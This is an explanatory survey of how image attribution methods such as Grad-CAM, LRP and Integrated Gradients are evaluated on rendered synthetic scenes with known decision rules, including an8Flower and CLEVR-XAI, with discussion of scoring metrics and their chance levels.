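# Rendered synthetic scenes with known decision rules as tests of attribution methods

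## Why attribution methods are tested on rendered scenes

An attribution method scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to a model's output. Nobody knows the correct scores for ordinary photographs, so researchers test these methods on rendered scenes, which software draws from a full description of the objects, lighting and camera. Each scene's label follows from a rule chosen in advance, so the designer knows which pixels matter under the rule and can compare the method's scores with them.

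Most of the models in these tests are image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog", and predicts the class with the highest score. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which combine many simple arithmetic steps using millions of weights learned from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the criterion the network uses, and it is hard to work out from the weights. For each prediction, an attribution method produces an attribution map (also called a heatmap or saliency map), a second image that is bright where the pixels counted most towards that prediction.

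### How the main methods work

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) distinguishes backpropagation-based attribution methods from perturbation-based ones. Backpropagation works through the network from output to input to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. The simplest attribution method uses that gradient as the score. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient over a series of blends between a baseline image, often plain black, and the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's change in value from the baseline to the real image. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real image and its output on the baseline.

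Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, giving each unit a share proportional to its contribution in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient but discards negative signals at each rectifier, a unit that lets only positive values through. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids that each respond to some pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result, so its maps are coarse.

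Perturbation methods don't need access to the network's internals. *RISE* (2018) repeatedly hides random areas of the image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's score is then roughly the model's average output over the versions that kept that pixel. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes how LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works on images. LIME cuts the image into patches called superpixels, runs the model on versions with some patches altered, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients become the patch scores.

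Researchers still compare older attribution methods. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Integrated Gradients and several relatives of Grad-CAM.

### Why photographs give no answer key

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "baseball bat", and the attribution map highlights the player and the glove but not the bat. The map may be wrong, but Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) point out in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that it may also be right, because a network can learn to recognise a bat from the things that usually appear with it. A researcher who marks the map down for missing the bat is assuming that the network relied on the bat, which is what the map was supposed to help determine.

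Real classifiers do behave this way on some classes. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, tested networks that process an image as 196 patches. They dropped the patches one at a time, recorded how far confidence in the correct class fell, and divided the largest fall outside the human-drawn box around the object by the largest fall inside it. Across all correctly classified photographs in their main set, this ratio averaged between 0.35 and 0.68 for three differently trained models, so the object usually mattered more than its surroundings. But the ratio averaged 3.2 to 4.8 for ping-pong balls and 3.1 to 3.8 for ice-hockey pucks. In sports photographs, the models tended to rely on the people. Some high ratios come from poor boxes (for the class "rapeseed", one box held a few plants and another the whole field), which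 is another problem with using human annotations as an answer key.

Models can also rely on backgrounds, just as they can on players and gloves. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with text, tends to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks, even when the object shown is something else. Domeniconi and colleagues give a medical example in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, so the model learns to use the cross. A doctor would call a map that highlights the cross a bad one, but the map would be correct because it shows what the model uses.

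Covering an object and checking the model's output can mislead as a test of what the model uses, because the mask itself can add evidence. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) used this test and found classes for which the background still triggered the label almost every time. It also tested a photograph of a garden spider on its web, where the model labelled the background patches "spider web" both before and after the spider was digitally painted out. When a spider-shaped mask was then placed over the same spot in the spider-free picture, the label on the background patches changed to "garden spider". This example is a single image.

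Without known correct explanations to compare against, researchers have devised many other ways to evaluate attribution methods. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics. Some of these are easy to game. Average Drop, a popular one, measures how much confidence the model loses when only the highlighted parts of an image are kept. Domeniconi and colleagues note that a map that highlights everything gets the best possible score.

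### The common recipe

The details of tests on rendered scenes vary a lot, but most tests follow the same seven steps. A simple decision rule, for example, assigns an image to class 1 if it contains a cube and to class 0 otherwise.

1. A program describes the scene: which objects it contains, their shapes, colours and positions, the lights, the camera.
2. Graphics software renders the image. It can also render a second copy with the lights off and one flat colour per object, which shows exactly which pixels belong to the cube.
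3. The decision rule assigns the label.
4. Researchers train a model on thousands of such images.
5. They check on fresh images that the model gets the labels right, and ideally that it gets them right for the intended reason.
6. They run the attribution method on the trained model.
7. They score the map against the ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that the map should highlight. Here that is the cube.

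Hesse and colleagues compare testing on rendered scenes to laboratory research, in which the experimenter controls every variable. The best-known tests each change a different part of the procedure. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) replaces the fixed label with a question about the scene. Kim and colleagues' SMERF uses rules that involve several objects. FunnyBirds renders the same bird again without its beak or wings.

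### From rule to model, and from model to map

The test compares a map with a rule, but the map is supposed to describe the model. The result therefore depends on whether the model relies on what the rule names and whether the map reflects what the model relies on. If either condition fails, the score is low, and the score alone doesn't show which one failed. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, named this difficulty and gave an example from a synthetic dataset of clustered points. The dataset's answer key declares the horizontal coordinate irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster by that coordinate. An attribution method that reported this correctly would be marked down for it.

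High accuracy makes it more likely that a model uses the intended rule, but does not guarantee it. In the cube example, a network could label every image correctly by recognising the shape of the cubes' shadows, and a perfectly faithful map of that network would score near zero against a mask of the cube. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their own masks leave out shadows which the model could in principle use. Because many models can fit the same data equally well, *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the tester also builds the model by hand. Building the model by hand ensures that it follows the known rule, but Akhavan Rahnama, who also favours taking the answers from transparent models, concedes that success on a simple model may not carry over to the opaque ones that people wanted attribution methods to explain.

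Designers who want to keep a trained network have other options. They can make the tempting shortcuts useless. Domeniconi and colleagues put six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds drawn from the same pool for every class, so a model that looked only at the background could do no better than guess among six. Their models reached about 99% accuracy, which is good evidence that they used the shapes, though it leaves open which part of a shape they used. Designers can also measure model reliance directly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who separate the features responsible for the label from the features that influence the model and aim at the latter, define the importance of a part *j* as

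*g*ⱼ = *f*(image) − *f*(image without part *j*),

where *f* is the model's output. In a rendered scene the part can vanish cleanly, with the background drawn in behind it and no mask left over. The weakness of the formula lies in redundancy. If either of two parts is enough for the model, removing one changes nothing, and both get an importance of zero.

The link from model to map can fail just as badly. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 cat photographs from 4,800 dog photographs in three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The networks trained in the first condition had clearly learned to use the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 when the watermark was correlated with the class and 0.79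 when it was not. Networks trained in the second condition scored about 0.89 in both cases.

Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark almost equally however the network had been trained, much as an edge-detection filter would. Whether a test image carried the watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how much attribution the area received, while the training condition explained at most 3%. Some of that attribution may be justified, since a watermark can disturb a network that never learned to use it. The network trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. All five methods also belong to the backpropagation family, so the result does not cover RISE or LIME. Still, anyone who had tested only the lopsided condition would have concluded that the maps revealed the shortcut. A high score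 can also mislead if what the rule names is the most eye-catching part of the picture.

### Three ways to score a map

Suppose the cube covers 400 pixels of a 100-by-100-pixel image. The three usual measures compare the map with the cube as follows.

Attribution share is the sum of the scores on the cube divided by the sum over the whole image. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy, and Kim and colleagues call it Attribution Focus Level. The map can't contain negative values, so researchers first convert signed scores, for instance by squaring them.

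Top-K overlap uses only the order of the scores. With K set to the size of the mask, it is the fraction of the 400 highest-scoring pixels that lie on the cube.

Intersection over union (IoU) also uses a set of pixels selected from the map. It divides the number of pixels in both the selection and the cube by the number in at least one of them. Kim and colleagues blur the map slightly, then again select the top K pixels.

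| Map of the 100 by 100 image | Attribution share | Top-K overlap | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score on every pixel (ties broken at random) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Score 3 on half of the cube, 1 on 200 pixels of its shadow, 0 elsewhere | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Score 1 on the whole cube, 0.05 on all other pixels | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show how far the measures can disagree. Faint attribution spread over a large background removes more than half of the attribution share but doesn't change the other two measures. Kim and colleagues prefer the share for a related reason. In their toy example, a map gives a score of 1 to the relevant object and 0.8 to an irrelevant one. The IoU is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the other, as if the map had given the irrelevant object no score, while the shares are 0.75 and 0.24.

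Arras and colleagues object instead that IoU favours maps that fill the object's whole outline, although a model may need only a small part of it. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own top-K overlap, which reaches 1 only if the top K pixels fill the mask. When both measures use the same K pixels, IoU equals o/(2 − o), where o is the overlap, so the two measures rank maps identically on any one image. An IoU of 0.5, a common pass mark, corresponds to an overlap of two thirds.

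The first row of the table gives the chance level, which is the score of a map that carries no information. For attribution share, it equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers, here 400 of 10,000 pixels, or 0.04. If the cube were closer to the camera and filled 3,000 pixels, the chance level would rise to 0.30. A share of 0.35 is therefore far above chance for the small cube but only slightly above it for the large one.

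Beating chance is easy. On a plain grey floor, nearly all the edges belong to the objects, so an edge filter that doesn't use the model at all would put most of its scores on the objects. Kim and colleagues include such a filter among their baselines, along with a map of random numbers.

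## Images in which one designed part decides the class

In the simplest tests, the designer changes one part of the image from class to class, keeps everything else the same or varies it at random, and uses that part's pixels as the ground-truth mask. The mask is correct only if the trained model uses the whole part and nothing else, and the designer has to argue for that separately.

### an8Flower

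Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) introduced an8Flower in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*. They believed it was the first dataset made for testing attribution methods. Until then, researchers had mostly asked people to judge attribution maps, which is subjective, or checked whether the maps covered the whole object, which assumes that the model ignores the surroundings.

They started from a single 3D model, an eggplant plant that came with the modelling program Anim8or, and altered one part of it to define each class. For each class they turned the plant through a full circle and rendered 40 frames. They cut five overlapping squares from each frame and rotated each square by five different angles, which gives 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 images per class. The images are therefore much less varied than their number suggests. The dataset has three variants:

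- *single-6c* has six classes, which differ only in the colour of the flower.
- *double-12c* has twelve classes, with the same six colours on either the flower or the stem.
- *part-2c* has two classes, one with balls on the flower and one with thorns on the stem.

Each image comes with a mask of the part that decides its class. Oramas and colleagues scored a map by keeping only the pixels above a threshold and computing their IoU with the mask. They repeated this for a series of thresholds and took the area under the resulting curve. They trained a small convolutional network on each of the first two variants. The scores below, in percent, come from their two-page summary, *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually* (2019).

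| Method | single-6c | double-12c |
|---|---|---|
| Selected filters, enlarged responses | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Selected filters, Guided Backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Selected filters, Oramas and colleagues' own drawing method | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 | 19.7 |

The methods in the first three rows all start with the paper's main idea, a sparse linear regression that selects the few internal filters whose responses best predict each class. They differ only in how they turn those filters into a picture. The third uses a version of Guided Backpropagation that Oramas and colleagues modified to remove grid-like artefacts. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and the "guided" version of each combines it with Guided Backpropagation.

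These scores look worse than they are. A map with no attribution outside the mask, and with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 inside it, would have perfect top-K overlap, but its area under the IoU curve would be only 50%, because the higher thresholds remove most of the part. A bigger problem is that the table has no chance baseline. A map with the same score everywhere gets the fraction of the image that the mask covers, and without that figure readers can't tell whether 15% is good or bad.

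Most of the spread in the table seems to come from how sharp each method's maps are. On single-6c, changing only how the selected filters are drawn raises the score from 16.8 to 22.5, while scores across all methods range from 15.6 to 22.5. Adding Guided Backpropagation also raises the scores of both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Oramas and colleagues cite earlier findings that Guided Backpropagation maps depend more on edges and first-layer filters than on the predicted class. They reply that they use it only to draw filters they have already chosen for the class. This is a reasonable defence of their own method, but it doesn't explain why the guided versions of Grad-CAM should count as better explanations. Their method scores 1.2 and 1.3 points higher than plain Guided Backpropagation, which is more than the variation of 0.6 to 0.8 points they report for these scores across five splits of the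 data.

### Cells with graded masks

An8Flower's masks treat every pixel as either relevant or irrelevant. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made masks with three levels. Their images are drawings of cells, which a program builds from simple formulas on three kinds of background. There are ten classes:

- circular cells that are plain, have a bar across them or have a plus sign inside
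- rectangular cells with borders in three different colours
- circular cells with one, three or eight tails
- images with no cell

The mask is 0.9 on the feature that distinguishes the class, such as the bar or the coloured border. It is 0.4 on the rest of the cell, which shows where the object is, and 0 on the background. Tjoa and Guan rescaled each attribution map to run from −1 to 1 and sorted its pixels into five bands: strong, moderate, zero, and two negative bands for evidence against the class. A pixel on the cell counts as a hit only if it falls in the same band as in the mask. They repeated the scoring over a range of thresholds and reported precision and recall, which here are roughly the fraction of highlighted pixels that were hits and the fraction of the cell's pixels that were hits.

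Tjoa and Guan tested eight methods on three networks, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet34. The networks' average accuracy was between 95% and 99%, but the attribution methods did poorly, with generally low recall and precision barely above 0.4 at best. The plain gradient had the highest recall, on AlexNet, because it put a broad halo around the cell. Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, also had fairly high recall, but only because it covered the image with a grid of artefacts. Tjoa and Guan recommend the plain gradient for finding the object roughly, when false positives don't matter. For the edges of features, they suggest using VGG or ResNet with either the gradient multiplied by the input or DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image.

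DeepLift's results also depended on how the scoring treated negative values. DeepLift often gave negative scores to features marked as important in the mask, and Tjoa and Guan note that taking absolute values would have raised its recall considerably. Its maps differed clearly in quality even between two correctly classified cells with eight tails.

Some of the low recall comes from the mask. Tjoa and Guan attribute a very large number of misses to the inside of the cell, which most methods left blank. But a network distinguishing a red border from a blue one gets no useful information from the inside of the cell, so leaving it blank may be correct. The 0.4 is a judgement about what a person would want to see. Tjoa and Guan say they want explanations to match human intuition, and they concede that there may be no unique way to define the masks.

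In the later journal version, Tjoa and Guan added mabCAM, a network that predicts both the class and the mask. Its average precision and recall were above 0.8, far higher than those of the other methods. But they trained it on the masks, with the mask error weighted five times as heavily as the classification error. It learned to mark cells the way the designers do, which doesn't establish that its own classifications depend on those pixels. It also classified only 90% of test images correctly. A method can therefore score high on this kind of test because it was trained to predict the kind of mask used to score it.

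### Small shapes on Where's Waldo backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues, who made the newest of these datasets, try harder to justify its masks. Their six shapes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, placed with random colour, rotation, size and position on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The test images use different backgrounds from the training images, so the network can't succeed by memorising scenes.

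Many of the shapes are very small, to challenge methods that highlight large areas. Grad-CAM and its relatives usually use the last convolutional layer, which may have a grid of only 7 by 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. If a shape covers 300 pixels and the method highlights only the cell that contains it, the attribution share is 300/1,024, or 0.29. For this dataset, Domeniconi and colleagues therefore applied these methods to an early layer, which has a much finer grid. Even so, a low score can result from a blurry map as well as from one that highlights the wrong place.

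They score maps by cosine similarity, which treats the map *L* and the mask *M* as long lists of numbers and computes

*L* · *M* / (‖*L*‖ ‖*M*‖),

the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists. It is 1 when the map is proportional to the mask. A map with the same score everywhere gets the square root of the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so for a shape covering 1% of the image the chance level is 0.1. A map that evenly highlights a quarter of the shape and nothing else gets only 0.5.

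Domeniconi and colleagues built the dataset to compare evaluation metrics, and they report how well each one correlated with the cosine similarity. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks, including the fairly modern Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Average Drop, which a map can score well on by highlighting the whole image, had the lowest correlation, and ARCC, their own combination of three measures, had the highest. The first measure is how differently the model's confidence changes when the most and the least important pixels are altered. The second is whether the map stays stable when the method runs again on the masked image, and the third is how little of the image the map highlights. This ranking of metrics depends on the accuracy of the dataset's masks.

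They argue from the uninformative backgrounds and the networks' high accuracy that one can "reasonably assume" the mask matches the model's evidence, and that any attribution to the background is definitely an error.

Accuracy shows only that the background rarely changes the winning class. The background may still affect the scores. Suppose the shape adds 10 points to the correct class's score, and the background shifts the scores by up to 2 points in either direction. The network would label every image correctly, but a faithful map would still give the background some attribution. Background pixels can also help identify the shape. For example, the pixels inside an empty circle belong to the background, but they help distinguish it from a filled circle.

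### What high accuracy leaves open

Networks can also reach high accuracy without using the whole marked part. In single-6c, a small patch of petal is enough to identify the flower's colour, but the mask covers the whole flower. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads. It marks only one corner of the fox's head or an arc of the cat's, on the grounds that an explanation needs only enough to tell the two apart. These smaller marks are closer to what a network might use, but they are still a guess, since a network could rely on any of the triangle's three corners.

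In a two-class test, a network can classify every image correctly while ignoring the marked part. A network trained on part-2c could learn to detect balls on the flower and predict "thorns" whenever it finds none. On a plant with thorns, a faithful map would then highlight the flower, where the balls are missing, and scoring against the mask would count this as an error.

The same problem arises whenever one class is defined by something missing, as with Tjoa and Guan's images without a cell. Their mask for those images is empty, but the methods mostly produced a lattice of spots. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for medical images, still uses this design. Its "normal" class is filtered noise, and its "abnormal" class is the same noise with circles added at the top left or bottom right. The circles are an obvious mask for the abnormal images, but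 the normal images have no part that could serve as one.

A map can also match the mask for the wrong reason. The effect that Clark and colleagues found with watermarks could occur in the single-part datasets too, because the part that decides the class also tends to stand out. In single-6c only the flower changes colour, and each Waldo image contains one plain shape on top of a crowd. A useful control would be a second network trained on plants whose flowers vary in colour at random while the stem decides the class. If a method still highlighted the flower, its good score on single-6c would be weak evidence that it finds the part the network uses.

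In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) argue that whole-part masks miss differences between parts, since an animal classifier may rely more on the face than the tail. They think it is easier to set a network's weights by hand than to design training images that prevent it from learning any unwanted rule. Their test images are small grids of designed patterns, and some classes depend on a single pattern in a particular cell.

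Because the researchers chose the weights, they can calculate each pixel's contribution, which varies a lot within one pattern. One row of three pixels has brightness ½, 1 and ½, and the network multiplies these by 1, 0 and −1. The contributions are therefore ½, 0 and −½. The brightest pixel contributes nothing and the pixel to its right counts against the class, but a mask covering the whole part would mark all three as equally relevant.

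With this more detailed answer key, Brandt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) both had a precision of about 0.7 on pixels that counted towards the class, but below 0.5 on pixels that counted against it. Ordinary masks cannot reveal this weakness. The key uses one definition of contribution, weight times brightness, and the researchers acknowledge that some methods aim to highlight something else.

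For trained networks, a single-part mask is better for detecting misplaced attribution than for judging how much of the part a map should cover. Arras and colleagues' objection to IoU therefore also applies to recall and cosine similarity, so attribution share is the safer measure here.

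## Questions about rendered scenes in CLEVR-XAI

In the single-part tests, the part that decides the class also tends to stand out, so a method can score well by highlighting whatever is conspicuous. Arras and colleagues removed this advantage in CLEVR-XAI by pairing each image with several questions. An image of six objects might come with one question about the colour of the cube and another about the material of the small sphere. The ground-truth mask moves from the cube to the sphere while the image stays the same, so an attribution map that doesn't change with the question can't match both masks.

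If an attribution map is the same for every question about a scene, its shares on the different objects add up to at most 1. In a scene with *n* objects, each equally likely to be the subject of the question, the map's average share on the subject is therefore at most 1/*n*. CLEVR-XAI's scenes contain 3 to 10 objects, and if all eight numbers are equally common, the limit averages 0.18. An edge filter, or any other method that only separates objects from background, can't score above this limit on average.

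The dataset has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, or about 14 per image. Arras and colleagues made the images with the generator from CLEVR, an older dataset, and use the new dataset only for scoring. They train the network on CLEVR itself, which has 70,000 training images and about 700,000 training questions. *CLEVR-X* (2022) is a separate dataset that adds written explanations to CLEVR's questions.

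### How the generator makes a scene and a question

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed *CLEVR* to test whether networks that answer questions about images reason about the image content or exploit regularities in the data. A network trained on photographs may answer "snow" when asked what covers the ground only because people mostly ask that about snowy pictures. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its observers.

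A CLEVR scene starts as a list of three to ten objects. For each object, the generator randomly picks a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (small or large), a material (shiny metal or matte rubber), one of eight colours, and a position. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. The generator makes sure that no two objects intersect and every object is at least partly visible. It then shifts the lights and camera slightly and renders the scene on a plain grey floor.

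The list also records spatial relations, which need exact definitions because words like "behind" are vague. The generator projects the camera's viewing direction onto the floor, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction.

Every question has a functional program, a sequence of simple operations that computes the answer from the object list. For "How many red things are there?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 program templates, each with about four wordings, and the generator fills in details such as colours and shapes. The generator avoids ill-posed questions, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when several cubes fit that description. It also avoids degenerate questions. The same question would be degenerate if the scene had only one cube, because the sphere would not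 be needed to identify it.

The generator balances the answers within each family of questions. Johnson and colleagues checked this with a network given the questions but not the images. On questions about a single attribute, its accuracy was close to the chance levels of 50% for size and material, 33% for shape and 12.5% for colour.

The generator picks each object's attributes independently, so the other objects in the scene and the floor contain almost no information about that object. This makes the scenes useful for testing attribution methods.

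### From a program to a mask

A simple question is about one attribute of one object, such as the material of the tiny cyan sphere, and involves no relations between objects. Its main mask, Single Object, covers the pixels of that object. A second mask, All Objects, covers everything except the background.

Complex questions can involve relations, comparisons, counts and combinations with "and" or "or". Their programs have 2 to 24 operations, 11 on average. Many of these operations return a set of objects, and Arras and colleagues build their masks from these sets.

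One example scene contains a small, shiny brown sphere, and the question is whether anything else is the same size as the shiny sphere. The program runs as follows.

1. *Scene* returns all the objects.
2. *Filter material* keeps the shiny ones, including the small brown sphere and a large purple cylinder.
3. *Filter shape* keeps the spheres among those, which leaves only the small brown sphere.
4. *Unique* requires that exactly one object is left, and returns it.
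5. *Same size* returns the other small objects: a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube.
6. *Exist* returns "yes", because that set isn't empty.

This program gives four masks. Each mask's chance level is an average over all the complex questions that have that mask, based on the mask sizes that Arras and colleagues report.

| Mask | What it includes | Objects in the example | Chance level |
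|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Every object returned by a *unique* operation | The small brown sphere | 0.05 |
| Unique First-non-empty | The same, plus the first non-empty set found when going backwards from the answer | The sphere and the three other small objects | 0.06 |
| Union | Every object returned by any operation after *scene* | All of those and the large purple cylinder | 0.12 |
| All Objects | Every object in the scene | Everything | 0.16 |

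None of these masks is correct. To answer "yes", a network needs the size of the brown sphere and any one of the three other small objects. If it uses the grey cube, a faithful map will highlight the cube, which counts as an error under the Unique mask. Unique First-non-empty includes the cube but also the other two small objects, so the same map will lose top-K overlap by omitting them.

The purple cylinder is in the Union mask only because the program filters by material before shape. If it filtered by shape first, the answer would be the same, but the intermediate set would contain the scene's spheres instead of its shiny objects, and the mask would exclude the cylinder. A trained network doesn't have to use either order. If the answer had been "no", every object would have mattered, because the network would have had to rule each one out.

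Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant objects can be defined in more than one way, so they provide several masks. Not every question has all of them. For example, a question about things that are either large purple cubes or green cylinders has no *unique* operation and so has no Unique mask. That mask exists for only 89,873 of the 100,000 complex questions.

### The network and the attribution methods

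The network is a Relation Network, which was among the best on CLEVR at the time. Four convolutional layers reduce an image of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 24 numbers in each. A recurrent network turns the question into a list of numbers. The relation module then combines pairs of cells with this list, processes each combination and adds up the results. Three final layers choose one of 28 possible answers.

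The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly and 93.3% of the complex ones. It was weakest at counting, with accuracies from 72.2% to 93.0% on the question types that involve numbers of objects.

Arras and colleagues compared eleven methods, counting Guided Grad-CAM separately. Most appeared in the tests described earlier. VarGrad is like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

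LRP's results here depend heavily on the rule it uses to pass relevance back through the network. Suppose a unit has a relevance score of 8 to pass back, and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its activity. The basic rule divides the score in proportion to the signed contributions, which add up to 2, so the inputs get 12, 4 and −8. The best version in this test counts only positive contributions, so the inputs get 6, 2 and 0. With the basic rule, large positive and negative scores can build up from layer to layer, and Arras and colleagues found that it performed very poorly when they used it throughout the network. Excitation Backpropagation is the same as LRP with the positive rule in every layer, so it differs from the best version of LRP only in the layer next to the image.

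### Results on simple questions

The February 2021 version of the paper reports the following averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The target is the object the question is about.

| Method | Share on target | Top-K overlap on target | Share on all objects | Share on targets over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
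| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
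| Chance level | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | at least 0.06 |

Nine of the eleven methods put far more than 0.18 of their attribution on the target, so their maps must depend on the question. This is the most useful result of the test, and the single-part datasets couldn't have produced it. Arras and colleagues didn't test an edge filter or a random map. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), which describes CLEVR-XAI and other earlier tests as limited, found on its own synthetic images that popular methods often did no better than these baselines. In CLEVR-XAI, the limit for maps that ignore the question serves much of the same purpose.

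Guided Backpropagation put 0.58 of its attribution on the right object here, so it does more than trace edges, contrary to what critics have said. However, other researchers reached the opposite conclusion by randomising a network's weights.

Integrated Gradients has the highest share of attribution on all objects together, 0.97, but this is partly due to its baseline. Arras and colleagues got the best results with a plain grey baseline made from the average colour of the training images. The floor is also grey, so it hardly differs from the baseline and gets almost no attribution whatever the network does. The share on the target object is a better test, and on that measure Integrated Gradients scored 0.14 lower than LRP.

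Grad-CAM did worst, and the design of the network explains a good part of this. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, and this network takes in the question only after that layer. The layer's 24 grids are the same for every question about an image, so Grad-CAM can only weight them differently. A grid that responds to spheres is active on all the spheres in the scene, and giving it more weight doesn't single out the cyan one. The gradients at individual cells could do so, but Grad-CAM averages them over the whole grid first. A map that put 0.32 of its attribution on objects and ignored the question would put about 0.06 on the target on average, only a little less than Grad-CAM's 0.09.

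The coarse grid hurts Grad-CAM here, as it did with the small Waldo shapes. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to about 18 by 18 pixels, while a small object covers 189 pixels on average. Even if Grad-CAM highlighted a single cell centred exactly on a small object, at most about 0.4 of the attribution would fall on the object after it enlarged the grid.

### Squared scores

The comparison is also unfair to Grad-CAM in one respect. Most methods produce three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them into one. For attribution share, the best ways for the methods other than Grad-CAM all involved squaring the scores, and the best for the plain gradient squared them twice. Squaring gives strong scores more weight, so if a map gives 3 to each of 400 pixels on the target and 1 to each of 1,200 pixels elsewhere, its share rises from 0.50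 to 0.75.

Grad-CAM produces one score per pixel, and Arras and colleagues left those scores unchanged but squared LRP's. This difference exaggerates the gap in attribution share. It can't explain the whole result, because squaring positive scores doesn't change their order, and Grad-CAM also had the lowest top-K overlap. Because of the squaring, LRP's 0.85 shouldn't be read as the proportion of the original LRP scores that lie on the target.

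### Object size and the network's confidence

All the methods had a higher share on large, fully visible targets, and some improved enough to change the ranking. The plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and overtook Integrated Gradients, which rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Guided Backpropagation dropped from the middle of the table to ninth place. Only LRP and Excitation Backpropagation kept their positions at the top.

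Arras and colleagues take this as a sign that questions about small or partly hidden objects are harder for the network. But geometry explains some of the increase. Suppose a map covers the target evenly and spills over its edge by two pixels on every side. The share inside the target is 196/324, or 0.60, for a target of 14 by 14 pixels, and 1,156/1,444, or 0.80, for one of 34 by 34 pixels. The same amount of blur therefore puts about twice as large a share outside the small target. The chance level is also more than twice as high for the large targets.

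The effect of confidence is smaller but harder to dismiss as an artifact. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions for which the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, LRP's share rose from 0.85 to 0.90, that of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.75 and that of Guided Backpropagation from 0.58 to 0.63. Larger targets in these questions are unlikely to explain the gains, because the plain gradient is so sensitive to size that it should then have improved most, and it rose only from 0.49 to 0.51. It seems more likely that the network draws on several objects when it is less sure, as Arras and colleagues suggest. In that case a map with a share below 1 may be correct.

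### Settings chosen on the scored data

Arras and colleagues tried alternative settings for each method on the simple questions, then reported the best score on those same questions. With almost 40,000 questions, a setting is unlikely to have scored best by luck. They kept the chosen settings for the complex questions, where the methods ranked in much the same order. But the scores show how each method performs with its best settings, and someone using the method on photographs has no masks to find those settings with.

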